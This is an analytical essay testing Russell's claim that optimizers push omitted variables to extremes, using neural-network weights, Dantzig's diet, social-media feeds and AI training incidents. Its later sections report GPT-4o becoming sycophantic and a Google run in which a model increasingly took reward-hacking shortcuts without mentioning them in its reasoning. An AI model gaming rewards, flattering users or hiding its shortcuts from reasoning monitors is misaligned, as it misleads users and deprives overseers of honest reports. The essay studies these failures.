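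Another commenter proposed that engineers give separate systems small jobs, such as arranging equipment from a catalogue on a factory floor or cutting a piece of wire, and erase each system's memory when its session ends, instead of building a machine that cares about the world's supply of paperclips. According to this commenter, most reliable software already works in a similar way. The reply was that companies might drop such limits if they reduced performance, and that much valuable work may not divide into such small jobs.

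Giving a system a small job protects omitted variables better than making it cautious does, because a system that only draws factory layouts has few ways to affect anything else. Russell's problem can still occur within the job. If nobody mentions walkways and closer machines mean faster production, the layout that scores best will leave no room to walk. But an engineer can see that in the drawing and correct it before anyone builds the factory.

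### Parameters that hardly move

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected to the claim in a LessWrong discussion of whether safe AI has to withstand adversaries. Another participant believed Yudkowsky had conceded that Russell put the danger best, and paraphrased Russell as saying that variables people forget to specify are likely to end up at extreme values. Pope answered that this is "largely false for deep learning systems", whose parameters mostly don't become extreme.

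Training a neural network means adjusting numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the network's errors with a function called the loss, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. Large language models have billions of weights, so if optimization tended to push numbers to extremes, one might expect to see it in those weights.

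Pope also cited a mathematical result about very wide networks, those with a great many artificial neurons in each layer. With a suitable scaling of the weights, the average change in a weight during training approaches zero as the network gets wider. The result goes back to Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, who introduce the mathematics with a simple model. Its output is a sum over P parameters:

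output = (1/√P) × (θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ_P f_P)

Each θ is a parameter, and each f is a fixed function of the input. Suppose every f equals 1 or −1 for some input, and training has to raise the output by 1. Moving each of the P parameters by 1/√P in the helpful direction is enough, because each then contributes 1/P and these contributions add up to 1. Each parameter moves by 0.01 if there are 10,000 of them, and by only 0.001 if there are a million.

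So the parameters can stay almost still while the network's behaviour changes a great deal. Jacot and colleagues similarly note that in wide networks each activation, the value that a neuron computes from an input, changes very little, but the collective change is significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also finds that vanishingly small contributions from single neurons can add up to a significant change in the output.

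However, working language models are not in this limit, which physicists and computer scientists call the lazy regime. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a network in this regime does not learn features, so its hidden layers roughly keep their initial random representations. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts this with feature learning, in which the weights have to change substantially. Language models do learn features, so the wide-network result can't be the main reason their weights stay moderate.

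Pope is still right about most of the weights. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, examined 12 released language models from seven families. For each matrix of weights, Ding set aside the largest tenth and the smallest tenth by size and fitted a curve to the rest. One number describes the curve's shape, and it is about 1.20 for the random weights at the start of training. In the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of each model, the median after training was still between 1.186 and 1.204. In the five models whose starting weights are public, training had changed the weights a lot without making the typical weight unusually large.

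The exceptions are more interesting for Russell's claim. Pope mentioned that the weights in layers that rescale signals can grow into the hundreds in some designs. Ding also saw isolated weights separate from the rest, among the extreme values that the fitted curve leaves out. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme weights in the second layer and the last two layers of Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B.

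Activations can be more extreme still. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. They influence which parts of a text the model attends to, and removing them can make the model worse. The loss measures only prediction errors, not the size of activations, so this is something like Russell's pattern inside a network, where a quantity left out of the objective becomes extreme because that helps the objective. But Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters without such outliers by replacing the usual training algorithm with one chosen to avoid them.

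This is quite different from what Russell meant. His variables describe the world, and he was worried about the ones people care about. Hardly anyone cares about a single network weight for its own sake. Weights also don't fit the formal definition of an omitted variable, because the loss depends on them. The nearest thing to an omitted variable in training is a combination of weight changes that leaves the loss the same. Plain gradient descent makes no such change, because the loss has no slope in that direction. This is another case of the ties between unconnected variables.

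Moderate weights also don't limit what a network does to the world. A network that drives a car can have every weight between −1 and 1 and still set the car's speed to 180 miles per hour. Pope called his example about weights "mostly irrelevant" and meant it only to show that classical optimization is a poor source of intuitions about deep learning. It does show that, because training does not drive every free parameter to its limit.

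### Training on a metric and pursuing it

Pope's next point is harder to answer. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 intensively to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, but GPT-3 doesn't behave as though it wants a low loss. When asked to choose its own training material, it doesn't automatically pick the most predictable text, even though that would make its loss very low. Pope compares this with the human visual system, which reduces errors in predicting what a person will see and can also influence what the person does. People don't sit in a dark room all day, although doing so would avoid nearly all such errors.

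Russell's sentence is about a system that is optimizing. When a network is trained, the optimizer is the training algorithm, and the network it produces may not itself look for ways to improve the score. GPT-3 did not choose its own data during training, so training never rewarded it for choosing easy data. Russell's cancer machine, by contrast, searches for the fastest way to reach its objective and finds one that nobody had thought of. Anyone who applies that example to a trained network has to show that the network searches this way too.

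Training can still push omitted variables even if the network has no goals. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and slightly prefer the flattering ones. Training on those ratings will keep making the chatbot more flattering as long as more flattery brings higher ratings. Russell gave a similar example in his 2020 conversation with Pinker for the Future of Life Institute. The algorithms that select content on social media "don't know that human beings exist at all", he said, but they learn to manipulate people in ways that serve the objective. Pope's point does not cover this kind of damage, because the algorithm causes it without pursuing anything.

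The disagreement is sharper over AI systems that plan. In the discussion that Pope joined, one participant described an agent with a model of the world and a value function that scores possible outcomes. The agent searches for the plan with the highest score. Suppose its designers want diamonds, but the value function gives some fakes the same score. The fakes are easier to make, so the agent can make far more of them, and a good search will lead it to do so. Such an agent optimizes whenever it decides what to do, much like a textbook optimizer.

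Another participant replied that a trained agent would not search through every possible plan. Because training had rewarded it for getting real diamonds, it would mostly think of plans like the ones that worked before, just as a person who wants a million dollars doesn't usually look for a way to fool themselves into believing they have it. The participant compared the agent to someone who generates 10,000 pictures with a program that makes realistic faces and keeps the five that a face detector scores highest. They were willing to bet that all five would still be faces, even if an unlimited search could find a meaningless pattern with a higher score.

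This is plausible, and it fits the repaired claim, which requires a strong enough optimizer. An agent that picks the best of 10,000 familiar plans is a much weaker optimizer than one that searches all possible plans. But limiting an agent to familiar plans does more to prevent fakes than to protect what people left out of the objective. Ordinary diamond mines can ruin rivers, and an agent that copies successful miners would do the same damage.

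*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, replies more generally to arguments from existing networks. It grants that these arguments are supported by evidence and some fairly convincing theory, while the traditional case that alignment is very hard is almost purely theoretical. But it holds that the two sides are discussing different kinds of system. On this view, the fact that GPT-3 doesn't try to minimize its own loss is little evidence about a future machine that does optimize. A defender of Russell can take this position, but then can't consistently cite the failures of today's chatbots as evidence for Russell's claim.

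Among academic philosophers, Neth addresses Russell's sentence directly, accepting its picture of an optimizer and asking when optimizing an incomplete objective does harm. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, doesn't discuss the sentence but criticizes a similar argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that advanced AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Svarc replies that this doesn't establish how much power a system will seek or what it will give up to get it. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but gaining more power isn't always best for him. Svarc argues that to conclude that AI would destroy humanity, one would have to show that seeking power, even if it means destroying humanity, is the system's best option for a wide range of plausible goals.

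Russell's claim has a similar gap, since a link to the objective doesn't determine how far an optimizer will push a variable. Svarc adds that more capable agents may have more varied goals, perhaps including deference to people or a dislike of violence.

### A machine that knows what people meant

Pinker had put a stronger version of that last idea to Russell, telling him that stories like the cancer machine refute themselves. In another of these stories, a machine told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it not to. Pinker said such stories need designers who would give an untested system control of the whole planet's infrastructure, and a supposedly intelligent system that pursues one goal regardless of every other effect. Even a car, he said, has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He called such a system "self-evidently unintelligent",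 and he counts avoiding such idiocies as part of intelligence.

Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish. The problem disappears under that definition, but nobody has explained how to build such a machine. The standard model doesn't produce one, because, as Russell had told Brooks, a machine can know what people want without having that as its objective.

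Pinker had already accepted much of this. Earlier in the conversation he cited the philosopher David Hume's view that reason can't set its own goals, and agreed that what one wants and how to get it are logically independent. He also said that algorithms that reproduce past discrimination when they select people have the wrong goal, not too little intelligence. The same could be true of a machine that gives everyone tumours. His argument is more convincing as a claim about engineers, who know that cars need brakes and would not build such a machine.

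Russell called the difference between one goal and many a "red herring", because a machine that weighs several goals against each other still produces a single ranking of possible futures. A list of a thousand goals would probably omit a million others. His example was the colour of the sky, which doesn't appear on lists of human values because nobody is proposing to change it, though many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

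He then restated his 2014 claim and added a reason. The optimizer will typically set the omitted variables to extreme values, he said, "because that gives you better optimization" on the listed goals. He had not given this reason in the 2014 comment or in the sentence in *Human Compatible*. The reason shows that Russell had coupled variables in mind by 2020 at the latest. He also said that the result holds "under fairly general algebraic conditions", but did not state them. His own example shows why the conditions matter, since most machines would gain nothing by changing the colour of the sky. A machine told to cool the planet might, because reflective particles high in the atmosphere would cool it and also make the sky whiter.

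Pinker's other safeguard was testing. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error in the circuit. To test a machine with global reach, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker replied that if the world is too chaotic for engineers to foresee every failure, it is also too chaotic for a machine to outwit everyone, and that the machine can learn only as fast as its experiments allow. That is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine carries out a flawless plan for taking over the world, but a machine can do a great deal of damage without foreseeing much.

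Russell's example of such damage came from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to an algorithm that maximizes a badly designed objective, roughly its profits. Russell said the people who work in the industry have their own preferences about the future, but these have little effect on what it does. Pinker thought a simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage that fossil fuels do to others. But damage that nobody has to pay for is an example of what Russell means by something left out of the objective. Russell also said that people had pointed out the danger a century earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain why the harm continued.

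Russell and Pinker ended up closer than this suggests. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings, but he wanted people to discuss how such AI could fail. Pinker admitted that he might have overestimated AI researchers' common sense.

Pinker and Russell also both underestimated language models. Pinker complained that when you asked a digital assistant for nearby fast food restaurants other than McDonald's, it gave you a list of McDonald's. Russell said that deep learning systems don't really know things, and that he just smiled when people claimed that making them a thousand times larger would make them more intelligent than humans. Current language models easily handle requests like Pinker's, and they can also tell that people who ask for a cancer cure don't want tumours.

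This helps Pinker's case, because designers no longer have to list everything people care about. The colour of the sky may be on nobody's list, but a language model can predict that people would object to orange with pink stripes. A designer could tell a machine to avoid anything people would object to. That instruction covers things nobody has thought of, so Russell's argument about the million missing goals has less force against it. A language model also holds far more information about what people want than anyone could write by hand, though perhaps still less than the astronomical amount that a very capable maximizer would need according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

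But the machine also has to act on what it knows. Svarc discusses an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a language model had to work out the value of an expression, asking the user for any unknown numbers. It did this correctly when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked an unnecessary question before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all the numbers were known. Svarc points out that this mistake is harmless, and that Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show such failures, so they are little evidence of how common the failures are. The example does show that a model can fail to follow a clear instruction even when it handles similar cases correctly.

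A machine can also make small errors in predicting what people would object to, and these errors matter more when it considers more plans. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is harmful but the machine wrongly predicts that nobody would mind it. A machine that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a machine that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find several. If the harm also saves time or money, one of these plans may well score highest, in which case the machine will choose it. The railway agent that Cross and colleagues described in 2026 fails in this way.

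A machine could reduce this risk by considering fewer plans, or by describing its plan to people and waiting for an answer. The second option is much more practical than it was in 2014, because language models can explain a plan in ordinary words and understand the reply. But like Midas's robot, the machine will ask only if the answer could change how it scores its plans.

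## What happens to omitted variables in practice

Only real cases, not a theorem, can show how often people give machines objectives that push forgotten variables to extremes. In each case, it matters what the objective rewarded, what it left out, how the two were linked, and how far the omitted variable moved.

### A diet of vinegar

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 and tested it on a realistic problem from the economist George Stigler, who had looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy. Stigler had prices for 77 foods and minimum amounts for nine nutrients, counting calories as one. By trial and error he got the cost down to $39.93 a year. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts how nine clerks with desk calculators then took about 120 person-days to find the true minimum, $39.69, from the same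 data.

The objective was to minimize cost, with no allowance for taste or variety, which usually cost money, so both suffered. Stigler's diet for 1939 included 285 pounds of dried navy beans and 111 pounds of cabbage. Linear problems tend to produce this kind of monotony, because one with nine requirements has a cheapest solution that uses at most nine foods, which leaves at least 68 of the 77 at zero. Dietitians' low-cost diets at the time were two or three times as expensive because they allowed for taste, variety and custom. But Stigler pointed out that a slightly larger budget would buy much more variety, so only a diet very close to the minimum cost had to be so dull.

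In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He described the attempt in a 1990 essay, "The Diet Problem", which Conversable Economist quotes at length. He capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day. To avoid going hungry, he maximized how full he felt, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation, where he worked, and his wife Anne agreed to cook whatever came out.

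The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so all of it counted as filling. Dantzig decided vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit the mixture out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Dantzig set a limit of three cubes, and he called this the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

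The computer then recommended two pounds of bran a day. After he limited the bran, it recommended two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients. Anne had had enough, so she took some good ideas from the computer's menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

The figure of 500 gallons of vinegar is doubtful. Vinegar has roughly 200 calories a litre, so a limit of 1,500 calories allows about 7.5 litres, and 500 gallons would contain about 250 times that limit. Either the data also listed vinegar as almost free of calories, or the quantity became exaggerated in the nearly forty years before Dantzig wrote the story down.

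The bouillon example illustrates Russell's claim better. The objective was dry weight, and the omitted variable was salt. Bouillon cubes are mostly dry and very salty, so the score kept improving as the salt increased. At 2 grams of salt per cube, 200 cubes contain 400 grams, an extreme amount that is enough to kill an adult. The doctor's answer explains why nobody had written down a limit on salt.

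The vinegar is partly a different kind of failure, because it would have scored low on the same objective if the data had been right. But a program that searches 500 foods for the highest score will tend to pick one whose entry contains an error that raises its score. Someone checking a few foods at random would probably have missed the error.

Four rounds of fixes reduced the recommended quantities from tonnes to pounds, although limiting bran only replaced too much bran with too much molasses. Each fix also depended on someone checking the menu before anyone followed it.

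The vinegar example later came up in a LessWrong discussion of charity and social policy. One commenter wrote that solutions to optimization problems tend to push every variable without an explicit constraint to an extreme, so people have to choose which ideals to sacrifice for their main goals. This was close to Russell's claim, but without the "often". Another commenter replied that the real question was why anyone would use algorithms that routinely prescribe 500 gallons of vinegar a day. This critic preferred to write down the known constraints, draw plans at random from those that meet them, and keep drawing until one looks satisfactory.

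The answer was that choosing a plan at random doesn't add the missing constraint, so somebody still has to recognize and reject bad plans, just as with optimization. A donor who wants to reduce the harm done by blindness, but picks five charities at random from those with "blind" in their names, also gives up most of the good that a careful comparison could do.

Both had a point. If the few menus with a dangerous amount of salt are also the most filling, an optimizer picks one of them every time. A person who draws ten menus at random will probably miss them all, but those ten will be no more filling than average. Anne took a middle course by treating the computer's menus as suggestions and supplying the missing constraints from her own judgement. One man's diet is also weak evidence that something happens "routinely".

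### Feeds that reward engagement

Russell's most prominent real-world example is social media. In *Human Compatible* he argues that an algorithm maximizing clicks can get more of them by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict than by only learning what they like. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, in which case making users more extreme would increase clicks. The objective is clicks, and the omitted variable is users' opinions, which affect clicks by making users more or less predictable.

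This argument works only if the algorithm benefits from *later* clicks. Suppose that showing a moderate user more extreme posts loses one click a day for the first month and gains one a day after that. Over a year, the change adds about 300 clicks, so an algorithm scored on the whole year is rewarded for making it, but one that only estimates the chance of the next click is not. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), platforms largely choose the items they predict will get views, clicks and watch time. Choosing items this way could still make people more extreme as a side effect if extreme posts get the most clicks right away.

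There is reasonable evidence that ranking content by engagement favors extreme material. Stray and colleagues cite earlier work in which posts got more engagement when they were sensational, moralizing, toxic or hostile to the other side. For toxic posts, the evidence includes a field experiment. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalization with a reward for engagement increased consumption of ideologically extreme content. The effects on what people believe look much smaller than the effects on what they click on.

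During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. In related experiments, researchers reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources and also detected no effect on polarization.

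*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023; 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

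Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm has already changed its users. Before the study, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, so most of any such change may have happened before anyone measured it.

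Still, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations is not extreme. If opinions follow a bell curve, it moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in partisanship or in affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Users moved in one direction on average, whereas Russell's mechanism should push people on the left and the right further apart. The change in views about the Trump investigations fits his mechanism a little better, because it was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters.

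Political slant may not have been an omitted variable, since a platform's owner may want one. But Gauthier and colleagues cite a study which found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

Stray and colleagues added some of the missing goals to the ranking. Stray works at the Berkeley centre that Russell leads, and Hadfield-Menell, who helped prove the 2021 theorem about omitted attributes, is a co-author. They ran a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election in which 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The rest got one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts showing compassion and curiosity, or one that inserted news from credible sources with varied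 politics.

On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this small effect would undo about two and a half years of growth. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile political posts down the feed, found a similar effect of 2.1 degrees.

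The time people spent on each platform gives a rough test of the coupling condition, which requires the objective to keep improving as the omitted variable moves in one direction. If hostility always increased engagement, a less divisive feed should reduce the time users spend on a platform. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but it rose by 0.32 on X. An algorithm that perfectly maximized time on X would therefore not have favored the more divisive feed. The test is rough because time is only one part of engagement, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

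Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in a debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. The debate would be less segregated, but this is visible only when the whole network is analysed. Users would retweet 1.5 fewer posts each on average, although engagement would rise in about a third of the months. Engagement and segregation therefore seem to be linked, but weakly enough that the relationship can reverse from one month to the next.

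These experiments mostly measured opinions, feelings and platform use. They did not directly test whether an algorithm made users easier to predict. In Russell's argument, that predictability is why changing users would help the algorithm meet its objective rather than being only a side effect.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

A company that trains a language model at least knows what it rewarded. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response is scored using one or more reward signals, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This process can increase or decrease a quality that the reward leaves out, whether or not the trained model pursues goals.

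In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

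The objective was a weighted mix of signals, and the coupling came from users, who sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. But sycophancy was not completely missing from the objective, since the primary signal discouraged it indirectly. A small calculation shows why that matters. Let *s* be the amount of flattery, from 0 to 10. Suppose the primary signal gives a score of −s² and the users' ratings give 4s. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the total is

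−0.8s² + 0.8s

which is highest at s = 0.5. If its weight drops to 50%, the total becomes −0.5s² + 2s, which is highest at s = 2. Flattery has quadrupled but is still far from 10. It would go all the way to 10 only if the primary signal lost almost all its influence.

OpenAI's account contains no figure for how far the real model moved. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, but the tests it did have gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had just increased. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

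Some individual responses were extreme. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats Bloomberg's report that ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations. That reply shows how badly the model could behave, but not how much its average behaviour had changed.

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing the update that made its model flatter users. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. LeCun expected people to deal with bad objectives through quick fixes like this one. It worked because users could see the flattery and complain about it.

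### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

The change in Google's example is much harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

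The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on LessWrong. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, which Google measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

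If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it admitted fell only from about 89 to 80. So the 61% figure mostly reflects the model's reduced use of certain words, and it greatly overstates the drop in admitted shortcuts.

The omitted variable is how honestly the reasoning describes what the model does. A shortcut that the model doesn't mention can still earn the task reward and avoids the penalty, so the score improves as the reasoning becomes less honest. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention more than tripled, but it didn't reach an extreme, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of them at the end. Nobody knows what the share would have been after a longer run.

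Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because models may learn more shortcuts during training anyway.

This omission is worse than its size suggests because developers use a model's reasoning to find other problems. Training that makes the reasoning reveal less also makes other omissions harder to find and fix. Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

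### Shifts under stronger selection

Stronger optimization need not push an unrewarded quality very far. Take the length of a chatbot's answers, and suppose that longer answers tend to score slightly better, with a correlation of 0.3. The chatbot writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If length and score both follow a bell curve, the chosen answer will on average exceed the usual length by

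0.3 × m(n)

standard deviations, where m(n) is how far the best of *n* scores typically lies above the mean. For 10 answers m is about 1.54, for 1,000 it is 3.24, and for a million it is 4.86. The chosen answer is therefore longer than usual by 0.46, 0.97 and 1.46 standard deviations. Multiplying the number of answers by 100,000 adds only one standard deviation to the length.

Training can go further than this because it changes the answers the chatbot writes. If each round makes the typical answer half a standard deviation longer, and longer answers keep scoring better, 20 rounds make it ten standard deviations longer. Often longer answers won't keep scoring better, because readers eventually get tired of them. The score then peaks at a middle length, as with engine temperature, and answers stop getting longer there.

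### Which cases people write up

These examples can't show how often omitted variables go to extremes, because somebody chose each one as worth reporting. Dantzig would have had no story if the computer had produced an ordinary diet. Suppose a set of machines has 1,000 omitted variables, of which 10 go to extremes and 990 hardly move. If people write up 8 of the 10 and only 2 of the 990, then 80% of the published cases are extreme, although the true rate is 1%. Adding more anecdotes doesn't correct this, because they are selected in the same way.

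Experiments that fix their list of outcomes in advance are less affected, because the researchers also have to report the outcomes that didn't change. Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes before their experiment and found significant changes in three: polarization, time on the platforms, and how positively people described their experiences, which declined slightly. They found no effect on news knowledge, well-being or empathy for the other side. Gauthier and colleagues combined their survey questions into seven measures, including engagement, which is close to what a platform optimizes. When they switched the algorithm on, three of the other six changed by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations.

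In these experiments, omitted variables often moved, but only a little. The results probably overstate how often such variables move, because researchers choose to measure outcomes that they suspect will change. The experiments lasted only weeks or months, and the algorithms they tested could only choose what appeared on a screen.

Slow and moderate changes are also less likely to be reported. OpenAI noticed the flattery because it was blatant enough for users to complain within days. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after that, so an earlier update that made ChatGPT slightly more flattering could have passed every check and left no record.
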